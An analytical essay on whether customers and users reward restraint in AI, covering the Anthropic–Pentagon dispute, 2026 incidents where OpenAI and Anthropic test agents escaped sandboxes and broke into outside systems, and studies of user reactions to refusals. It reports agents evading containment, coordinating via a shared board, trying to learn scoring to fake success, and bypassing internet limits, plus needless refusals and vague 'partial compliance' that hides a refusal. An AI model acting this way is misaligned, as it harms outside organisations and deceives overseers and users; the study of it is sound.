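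On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. On 18 November, the government urged the court to deny the request, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude with other models in a fast-tracked migration, which Vincent (2026) described in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

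### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

The two disputed limits were promises by the department. The California district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. One safeguard in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the safeguard couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the department had deployed it. Deleting the two clauses would therefore have changed what the department was allowed to do but not the model's answers.

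A model with a limit trained into it may refuse a request even if the contract allows it. This happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

The appeals court counted such refusals against Anthropic even though the company had resolved them, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could supply an altered version later. Lin gave more weight to the department's practice of testing every new model before approving it. Those tests would probably catch a model that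 refuses routine work, but they could miss one that refuses only in rare circumstances.

The difference limits what the dispute can show about agents. Two developers could sell identical models under different contracts, and a buyer who preferred the looser contract would not be choosing a less restrained agent. The department demanded fewer restrictions on its own conduct. That demand may still have created pressure to loosen the models, since a developer that signs an "any lawful use" clause has a reason to train out refusals that interfere with lawful uses.

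### Who should set the limits

The department argues that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk, even if it never intends sabotage. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Michael claimed that Anthropic had told the department to call in real time whenever it wanted an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and an offer of exceptions may have been meant as a concession. Even so, a commander would understandably not want to depend on such a call.

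One of Anthropic's reasons was reliability. It considered Claude too error-prone for lethal autonomous warfare, and thought a surveillance system might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The maker of any product might refuse to approve a use that it believes the product can't perform safely. The other reason was political. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible new forms of surveillance that existing laws weren't written for, so a use could be lawful and still damage democracy. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

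Congress could settle the surveillance question by updating the law. Until it does, limiting the model to "lawful" uses is a weak constraint in the cases that worried Anthropic, especially when the buyer belongs to the government that interprets the law. On the other hand, voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. The appeals court majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that they were irrelevant to the supply-chain question. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson replied in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

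The two sides disagreed about whether the model should be more restrained than the law requires towards outsiders, such as the Americans whom a surveillance system would watch. Neither side wanted a model that lies or breaks the law, so the case provides little evidence about whether buyers reward deception.

### How other customers reacted

The California district court recorded that more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that full enforcement would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

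*Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), however, had told customers on 5 March that the vast majority of them were unaffected. That statement was based on the narrow wording of the department's letter, while the forecast assumed that Hegseth's broader ban would stand. Anthropic also had different aims for the two audiences, since it needed to reassure its customers and to convince a judge that it faced serious harm.

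The forecast was never fully tested, because Lin blocked the penalties after four weeks. Anthropic's later revenue shows no obvious damage. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, based on media reports, $16.8 billion in the third. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to 30 September, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Direct contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

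These totals are too coarse to rule out a substantial loss. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.9 billion between the first and second quarters. If the dispute had cost the company $1 billion in sales over that period, outsiders would have no way to tell.

The totals don't show that customers rewarded Anthropic for its stand either. The company attributes its growth to demand for Claude and new products such as Claude Code, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The same report gives a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A firm might stay with a supplier because it admires its principles, but it is very unlikely to spend nine times as much for that reason.

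Growth slowed from about 147 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, which may have causes other than a delayed effect of the dispute. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. In June, the Commerce Department also imposed export restrictions that led Anthropic to disable two of its newest models for all customers for a time.

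Individual consumers' reaction is even harder to isolate. Customers spending at least $100,000 a year accounted for $12 billion of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). The remaining $4.3 billion combines spending by smaller firms and individual subscribers. App downloads are a poor substitute because people can install a free app out of sympathy, or because its maker is in the news, and never pay for it. Subscriptions that began in the week of the ban and were still running months later would be better evidence.

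The clearest lasting effect was on work for the department itself. Interest in Anthropic's models returned quickly elsewhere in government. News reports that Anthropic filed in court described NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, deploying its new Mythos model in April. By December, Anthropic was offering a later version to public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud if they passed Anthropic's vetting, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). So Anthropic could still impose conditions on government buyers who wanted a powerful enough model.

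### What one buyer with coercive power can show

The department revealed a preference for fewer limits when it gave up a model it admired and took on the cost of moving classified work elsewhere. Those actions are stronger evidence than a survey answer. But the preference was not absolute, since the department kept negotiating after it had declared Anthropic a risk.

The behaviour of the department's contractors is much weaker evidence. A contractor that dropped Claude in March was protecting its military business, and would presumably have dropped any other model Hegseth named. Lin described the penalties as an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". If Lin is also right that the government was punishing public criticism, a company that set the same two limits without criticising the government publicly might have lost only the contract.

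Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause could matter more in the long run than the designation, because it applies to every developer that wants to sell AI to the department. How much a developer concedes will depend partly on how much it needs the money. Anthropic could refuse a customer that brought in a tiny share of its revenue, but a company that earned half its income from the military would find it much harder to refuse. Developers can also make a separate version for the military, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, so the looser limits don't have to apply to the models everyone else uses.

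If a developer removed a trained restriction from its general model to win or keep military sales, that would be evidence of wider selection. The penalties did not have that effect on Anthropic, which kept both of its contractual limits. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the company told the appeals court the ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A developer that gave in because it feared the same treatment would have little reason to announce it, so researchers would need to compare its models' refusals before and after the dispute.

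## What customers did after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

Hegseth's ban pressured other customers to drop a supplier. In the summer of 2026, customers had their own reason to leave, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Few business customers seem to have left either company, and businesses used more AI in the following months. This is weaker evidence that customers didn't care about the break-ins than it may seem.

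### The break-ins

The OpenAI case is the best documented. In July, the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got around these limits, left messages for one another and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later and disclosed its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

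Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake success on impossible tasks. They recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

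Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

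OpenAI's agents were aggressive towards outsiders and also disobeyed the company running them, so customers had reason to worry for themselves. But the tests used weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. The model that led the attack was also never for sale, so customers could punish OpenAI but couldn't cancel that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was for sale, played a smaller part. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked.

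### Business customers and revenue

The best record of customers' behaviour comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses. Ramp (2026) uses transactions from more than 85,000 firms and counts a firm as a vendor's customer in any month when it pays that vendor anything.

| Month in 2026 | Main disclosures | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
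| May | | 41% | 39% |
| July | OpenAI (21 July), Anthropic (30 July) | almost 44% | about 40% |
| August | OpenAI's full report (26 August) | 43.5% | 39.5% |
| September | Anthropic's fourth case (9 September) | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The May and July figures are from Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, and those for October from Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The series can't easily go back further. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) gives only 34.4 per cent for Anthropic and 32.3 per cent for OpenAI in April, but Ramp later changed its method, as it explained in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

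Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that in August, the first full month after OpenAI's disclosure, the share of firms paying OpenAI rose by only 0.09 percentage points, less than the rise in the share paying for any AI. This might be a small penalty. However, Ramp later lowered its August figures for both companies by about 0.3 points, or roughly 255 firms in a sample of 85,000. A revision that large could mask the loss of a couple of hundred customers.

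OpenAI then gained 1.1 points in September. It began rolling out a new flagship model on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the gain doesn't show that customers had forgiven the break-in.

Like the Yipit figures, these shares do not reflect how much each customer spends. Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, so losing a few large customers could cost the two companies more than losing thousands of small ones. Kitson points out that many of the largest companies are missing from the data because they manage their expenses through other providers.

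Revenue figures would cover the large customers, but much of the evidence is second-hand. The July baseline below comes from *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), a note by an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, published the day before OpenAI's disclosure. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) rely on unnamed sources. OpenAI's own statement comes from *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

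| Period in 2026 | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Run rates of $47 billion (Anthropic) and about $30 billion (OpenAI) | Analyst's figures |
| End of July | Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion | Unnamed source |
| Third quarter | Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion | Media reports |
| Third quarter | OpenAI's run rate up more than 70%, business run rate doubled | OpenAI |
| Late September | OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion a year | Unnamed sources |
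| By 1 December | 1.2 billion weekly OpenAI users | OpenAI |

The figures aren't fully consistent. Growth of 70 per cent from a run rate of $30 billion would give $51 billion, short of $70 billion, so the baseline may have been out of date. Rolfes put OpenAI's weekly users at about 900 million in July, which suggests strong growth since then, although the two counts may use different definitions.

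Anthropic's quarterly figure of $16.8 billion equals about $67 billion a year. If its run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, its revenue probably rose only modestly in August and September.

### Why spending stalled after July

Ramp's data show the same slowdown. Businesses pay for much of their AI use by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Their spending on tokens rose by 42 per cent in July, then by 1.5 per cent over August and September combined, according to Freedom Bunker. Because the slowdown began just after the first disclosures, it is the most plausible sign of punishment by customers in the data.

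But customers used more tokens throughout those two months. Their spending barely rose because the average price of a million tokens fell, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by the time Ramp published its August figures. Customers who had become afraid of agents would presumably have used them less.

Customers made no lasting move to weaker models. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent. Companies told Ramp that they were steering staff towards standard models because these were cheaper and still performed well. But by October, the most capable models accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending, slightly more than the month before.

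A fall in OpenAI's share of token spending in the autumn seems to reflect lower prices more than a loss of customer confidence. The share fell from 44.2 to 35.1 per cent between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, just after OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for safety reasons. In the same four weeks, OpenAI's average price fell by 42 per cent and Anthropic's by 16 per cent. OpenAI's share of tokens used fell by only three points while the total grew by 37 per cent, so its customers used about a quarter more tokens than before. Kharazian found that over the whole of October, spending grew slightly faster at OpenAI than at Anthropic. These token figures come from firms that use one of Ramp's tracking tools, and Ramp says they are not representative of its customers' total AI spending.

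Business customers seem to have objected more to the storage of their own data than to intrusions into other people's systems. Kitson reports Kharazian's view that Anthropic's Fable model had struggled because of its high cost and strict data-storage requirements. Anthropic had been criticized for telling users it would keep their data for 30 days. Like human review, stored conversations can help a provider catch misuse that harms outsiders.

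### Why growth does not prove indifference

Without a comparison group, fast growth could hide lost sales at OpenAI, as it could at Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. Ideally, researchers would compare OpenAI with a similar vendor that had no break-in to disclose.

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is the nearest candidate. The share of Ramp's firms paying it rose from 3.5 per cent in August to 6.3 per cent in October. Kharazian attributes the rise to its coding products and a popular consumer agent. OpenAI and Anthropic also had more customers in October than in August, so SpaceXAI's new customers had mostly not left them, though some may have moved part of their spending.

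Customers who wanted to punish OpenAI also had few alternatives without similar incidents. Its strongest rival, Anthropic, disclosed break-ins nine days later. If buyers thought every capable model carried the same risk, they had no reason to switch, however much they cared about it. They could have stopped using agents altogether, but that would have been a much bigger sacrifice than changing suppliers.

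The harm also fell mostly on outsiders. Rolfes provides a convenient way to see why this matters. He calculates what a completed task costs a buyer as

C = (c + F(1 − p)) / p

where c is the price of one attempt, p is the chance that it succeeds, and F is what a failure costs the buyer, such as staff time. He assumes that F is $17. Claude Opus 4.8, at $0.60 an attempt and an assumed success rate of 90 per cent, completes a task for about $2.56. Meta's Muse Spark costs only about $0.13 an attempt, but with an assumed success rate of 75 per cent it ends up at $5.83. Rolfes concludes that businesses should pay extra for reliability.

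His formula counts only the buyer's costs. Suppose an agent like Opus could raise its success rate from 90 to 95 per cent by breaking into other companies' systems whenever it got stuck. The cost of a completed task would fall to about $1.53. A buyer who cared only about money would then prefer the restrained agent only if the aggressive one added at least about $1 in expected penalties per attempt. If one attempt in a million led to a break-in that someone traced to the buyer, that break-in would have to cost the buyer nearly $1 million.

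OpenAI found that the Hugging Face attack did not improve its agents' scores, so customers had no chance to show whether they would accept break-ins that got their work done.

### Contracts, insurers and investors

Business customers could probably have left if they wanted to. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian reports that switching between models is getting easier and that customers have the stronger position in contract negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic. He bases the second point on conversations with businesses that had signed or seen such contracts. Public reports don't appear to name a large customer that left, paused or renegotiated because of the break-ins, but companies rarely explain why they end a software contract, and a customer could demand stricter security terms privately.

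Insurance could give buyers a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders. It replaces the risk of a rare, expensive lawsuit with a regular premium, and insurers can charge less for tightly controlled agents. But insurers had begun retreating from AI risks well before the break-ins. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related liabilities. A new exclusion in late 2026 may therefore continue an older trend. Better evidence of a response would be premiums that rose after July for companies using agents with broad access but stayed the same for others.

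Investors did not treat a break-in as disqualifying. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in July. OpenAI struggled to raise money at $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.4 trillion, and postponed its IPO to 2027. Its break-in may have contributed to these difficulties, but Freedom Bunker also reports an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic. The lower valuation was still almost 50 per cent above the $852 billion that Rolfes gave for OpenAI in July.

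### Models withheld from customers

OpenAI reacted more visibly than its customers did. After the break-in, it locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. On 20 September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that gave them tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

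OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model had no sales from which to judge whether customers would have minded. The models on sale that autumn had already passed their developers' checks, so their success can't show how customers would have treated the ones that failed.

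Withholding a model may lose a developer customers. In October, OpenAI's share of Ramp's firms stayed flat while Anthropic gained 1.1 points and SpaceXAI 2.2. One month of data can't establish that the missing model was the reason, but if it was, OpenAI lost customers to rivals by being cautious. That would put it under pressure to release the next model it has doubts about, even if no customer had asked for an aggressive one. OpenAI also expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and their developers may have less strict standards for release.

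The aggressive behaviour had not spread through sales. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had rewarded these attempts, which may have made the model more likely to repeat them in the July tests.

### How much freedom users give agents

People can also respond to risk by supervising agents more closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised the company's programming agent, Claude Code, several months before the break-ins. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from checking every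 action in advance to watching the agent work and interrupting when something looked wrong.

That kind of supervision works for mistakes the user can see. A programmer will probably notice when an agent edits the wrong file, but may not notice when it accesses somebody else's server, especially if the finished program works. Users' growing trust in an agent's work is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to hidden aggression towards outsiders.

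Ramp looked for unsupervised agents by comparing AI use across the days of the week. Unsupervised agents should work as much on Sunday as on any other day, which would give Sunday about 14 per cent of weekly use. Sunday's share fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. Ramp (2026) concludes that people still direct and supervise most business use of AI.

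The weekly pattern is better evidence of who starts the work than of who supervises it. An employee who launches ten agents on a Tuesday and ignores them produces the same pattern as one who approves every step. The decline may also reflect a change in who uses AI, if the early customers included more startups whose staff worked weekends. The comparison covers whole quarters, so it can't show whether anyone tightened supervision after July.

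Meanwhile, companies were using AI in more of their dealings with outsiders. In October, customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3 per cent of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, up from 0.8 per cent in June. He thinks many of these teams may be running chatbots. A support chatbot usually has less access to computer systems than a programming agent, so it is less able to break into others, but it has many more opportunities to mislead a customer.

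## How users react when a model refuses

A model refuses when it declines a request, whether for safety or policy reasons or because it lacks the ability. Users notice a refusal at once, whereas most customers only read about the 2026 break-ins, which harmed other people's systems. If users dislike refusals enough to leave, developers have a commercial reason to make models more obedient.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

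On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, read two models' answers and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier to label the rest. In an "ethical" refusal, the model declines because of safety, law or morality. In a "technical" refusal, it lacks the means to answer, for example when someone asks for the current gold price. Some answers included a disclaimer, meaning the model mentioned a concern or limitation but still attempted the task.

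| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Both models in a comparison answer the same request, so a difficult request can't explain the gap by itself. Pasch also adjusted for which models were competing and how long their answers were. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

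Voters seem to have objected more to the missing answer than to the moral concern. A model that voiced an ethical concern and then did the task beat an ordinary answer far more often than a model that refused did. Ethical refusals still did worse than technical ones, possibly because users find ethical refusals patronising, as Pasch suggests. Technical refusals may also have done better because requests for live data often have no good answer, so the competing model's reply may have been useless too.

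Many of the refusals also look unnecessary. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech or instructions for crime. It flagged only 30 per cent of the requests that had led to an ethical refusal. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11 per cent of the time when the tool had flagged the request and 7 per cent when it had not. For requests about illegal activity, the figure was 15 per cent. Voters were somewhat more tolerant of refusals with an obvious justification, but the refusing model still usually lost or tied.

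Voters pay nothing and don't commit to using the winning model, though Pasch calls their votes revealed preferences. Customers also choose a model for all their tasks, and it may refuse very few of them. In Pasch's data, an average of 2.7 per cent of answers are ethical refusals. If each refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points, refusing at that rate lowers its overall win rate by only one point. A small improvement in its other answers could make up for that.

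The people who vote on Chatbot Arena may also differ from the people who pay for chatbots. Voters are there to compare chatbots, and some probably make provocative requests to see what happens. The person who buys a support chatbot for a company is rarely the person who talks to it. A bank may be pleased when its chatbot refuses to give a customer legal advice, even if the refusal annoys the customer.

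### What users do after a refusal

In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used logs of real conversations to examine what people did after a model refused. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model replies, so a simple comparison would be misleading. With Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after other replies. The difference shrank to 3 points when Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked.

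The method relies on chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo began with exactly the same request, for a synopsis of an *Encanto* episode in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev used this randomness in four steps:

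1. Take one model's conversations from one dataset, and keep those whose first request has a moderation score above 0.01. Harmless requests score almost zero, so this low threshold keeps anything with some sign of risk.
2. Have another language model label each first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Record whether the user sends another message.
4. Compare refused and answered conversations that began with similar requests.

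For the main estimate, Kireyev used a statistical model that adjusts for the content and riskiness of every request, and then checked it by directly matching near-identical requests. The quantity of interest is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T = 1 means that the model refused, Y(1) is whether the user continues after the refusal, and Y(0) is whether the same user would have continued after an answer. Each conversation shows only one of the two, so similar conversations have to supply the other. If τ is −10 percentage points, then for every 100 users who met a refusal, ten fewer continued than would have done so after an answer.

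Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and dataset, and 13 of those combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. The conversations came from LMSYS, a public demonstration site with many models, and WildChat, a free chatbot that used OpenAI's models. For some WildChat models, Kireyev analysed a general sample of conversations, a sample of only risky requests, or both.

| Model and dataset | Effect of a refusal on continuing (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
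|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
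| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, before any chat training (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, refusals caused statistically significant losses of 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six estimates can't be distinguished from zero, but they don't all show that refusals were harmless. The interval for GPT-4.1 mini excludes a loss of one point or more, while the interval for GPT-4o mini on risky requests includes losses of up to 11 points.

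The harm to a business also depends on how often the model refuses. Refusals by the March 2023 version of GPT-4 were the most likely to end a conversation early, but it refused only about 4 per cent of the risky requests, so refusals cut short roughly 7 in every 1,000 of those conversations. The November 2023 version refused 16 per cent, which works out at about 22 conversations cut short in every 1,000.

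Users who keep talking after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Kireyev had a language model classify what people wrote after a refusal. Of the non-empty replies, 58 per cent repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20 per cent tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. This explains the odd result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where refusals seemed to keep people talking. Many of its users were trying again, and 41 per cent of their follow-ups were empty messages that prompted the model for another reply.

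The comparison works only if no hidden difference between requests affects both the model's reply and the user's next step. Kireyev calculated that, for six of the 13 combinations, such a difference could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal, but weaker ones could overturn some of the other results. When Kireyev repeated the analysis with labels from a different classifier, the loss for Vicuna-13b was no longer significant.

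The models are also old. The newest, GPT-4.1 mini, came out in April 2025, and the last conversations are from July 2025. The loss fell across the three versions of GPT-4, but the confidence intervals overlap and different people used each version, so this is weak evidence that users were getting used to refusals or that the refusals were getting better. GPT-4o's loss was more than twice as large in the general sample as in the risky one, so the same model can have quite different results with different users.

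The strictest models are the hardest to study this way. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 per cent of risky requests, so it had answered few requests similar to those it refused. Kireyev left it out of the 13 because the estimate was too imprecise.

Most importantly for market selection, Kireyev did not measure whether people came back. Someone who leaves after a refusal may return the next day with an ordinary request, and nobody in these datasets was paying for a subscription. Kireyev cites a study by Li and colleagues of a bank's chatbot, where a single failure to make progress preceded about 45 per cent of long-term abandonments. But people abandon a chatbot for many reasons, and a failure to make progress can be a misunderstanding rather than a refusal.

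### A wrong answer or no answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react when a model admits it doesn't know something and when it makes up an answer. They showed 599 American adults 18 general-knowledge questions, one at a time, each with a true answer, a false answer or a refusal. The researchers had used language models to write the false answers and did not tell participants which answers were false. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four, with or without a short explanation that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

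Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. True answers scored highest, about 0.75 points above false ones, and refusals scored lowest by a wide margin. Participants also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they noticed some difference, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

Explanations helped only when refusals were rare:

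| Refusals among 18 answers | Satisfaction with a refusal, no explanation | Satisfaction with a refusal, explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 (increase not significant) |

Even the best result in the table is below 2 on a five-point scale. Participants also judged the refusing AI's other answers to be about as accurate as those of an AI that never refused. A developer who trains a model to admit ignorance may therefore lose some user satisfaction without gaining any trust.

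Of the research on refusals, this finding comes closest to showing a reward for misleading the principal, because the person who receives the false answer also prefers it to a refusal. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on users' ratings could teach it to guess.

But the participants had no use for the answers and never found out which were false. Someone who was fined after relying on a false answer about tax would probably rate it differently. Participants' overall opinion of the AI, including whether they intended to use it again, also did not differ significantly between the groups, except that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the AI that never refused. This overall opinion is probably closer to a purchasing decision than the rating of a single answer is.

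### Refusals that look like help

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied different ways for a model to refuse requests on ethical grounds. They asked 480 people to imagine making requests for either a harmless or a malicious reason. One request was for classic jokes, either to fill a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find jokes that could be turned against certain groups.

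The model's reply could be a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer to help with something safer, or what the researchers call partial compliance. A partially compliant reply seems cooperative and covers the topic in general terms, but it contains nothing the user could act on and no mention of a refusal.

Participants liked full answers best, even when playing someone with malicious motives. They liked partial compliance second best. Compared with a full answer, it reduced satisfaction, perceived helpfulness and willingness to use the model again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants' reasons for asking made almost no difference to their ratings.

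Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to keep users happy without helping malicious ones. The vague answer protects outsiders because it is of little use to someone planning harm, but the approach works partly by hiding the refusal from the user. In the terms used for the café's agent, a model that partially complies is restrained towards outsiders, disobedient to its principal, and a little deceptive about the disobedience.

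That may be tolerable in a chatbot, where a dissatisfied user can ask again, but it would be worse in an agent. If the café's owner asks for fake five-star reviews and the agent replies with pleasant generalities about customer feedback, the owner may believe the reviews are on their way. Participants in the experiment saw one reply to each request and never had to rely on it, so their ratings don't show how people would feel when they found out the agent had done nothing.

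Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. One reason may be reward models, the automated systems that developers use in training to score a model's answers. The researchers gave six reward models the same five types of reply. These reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. A developer who trains on those scores will get a model that refuses more bluntly than users would like.

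### Strict models with large market shares

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how people choose between models that may refuse. They found that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones but still have larger market shares because their answers are better. This suggests that refusals don't drive away many customers. Lower-quality open-source models compete by answering risky requests that stronger models refuse.

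The analysis relies on votes, so it has the same weaknesses as Pasch's. But it suggests that capability can outweigh the disadvantage of refusing, and that permissive models may keep a niche without taking over the market. Kireyev and Vitorino also estimate that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could make the market more concentrated, because the open-source models would lose their advantage on risky requests.

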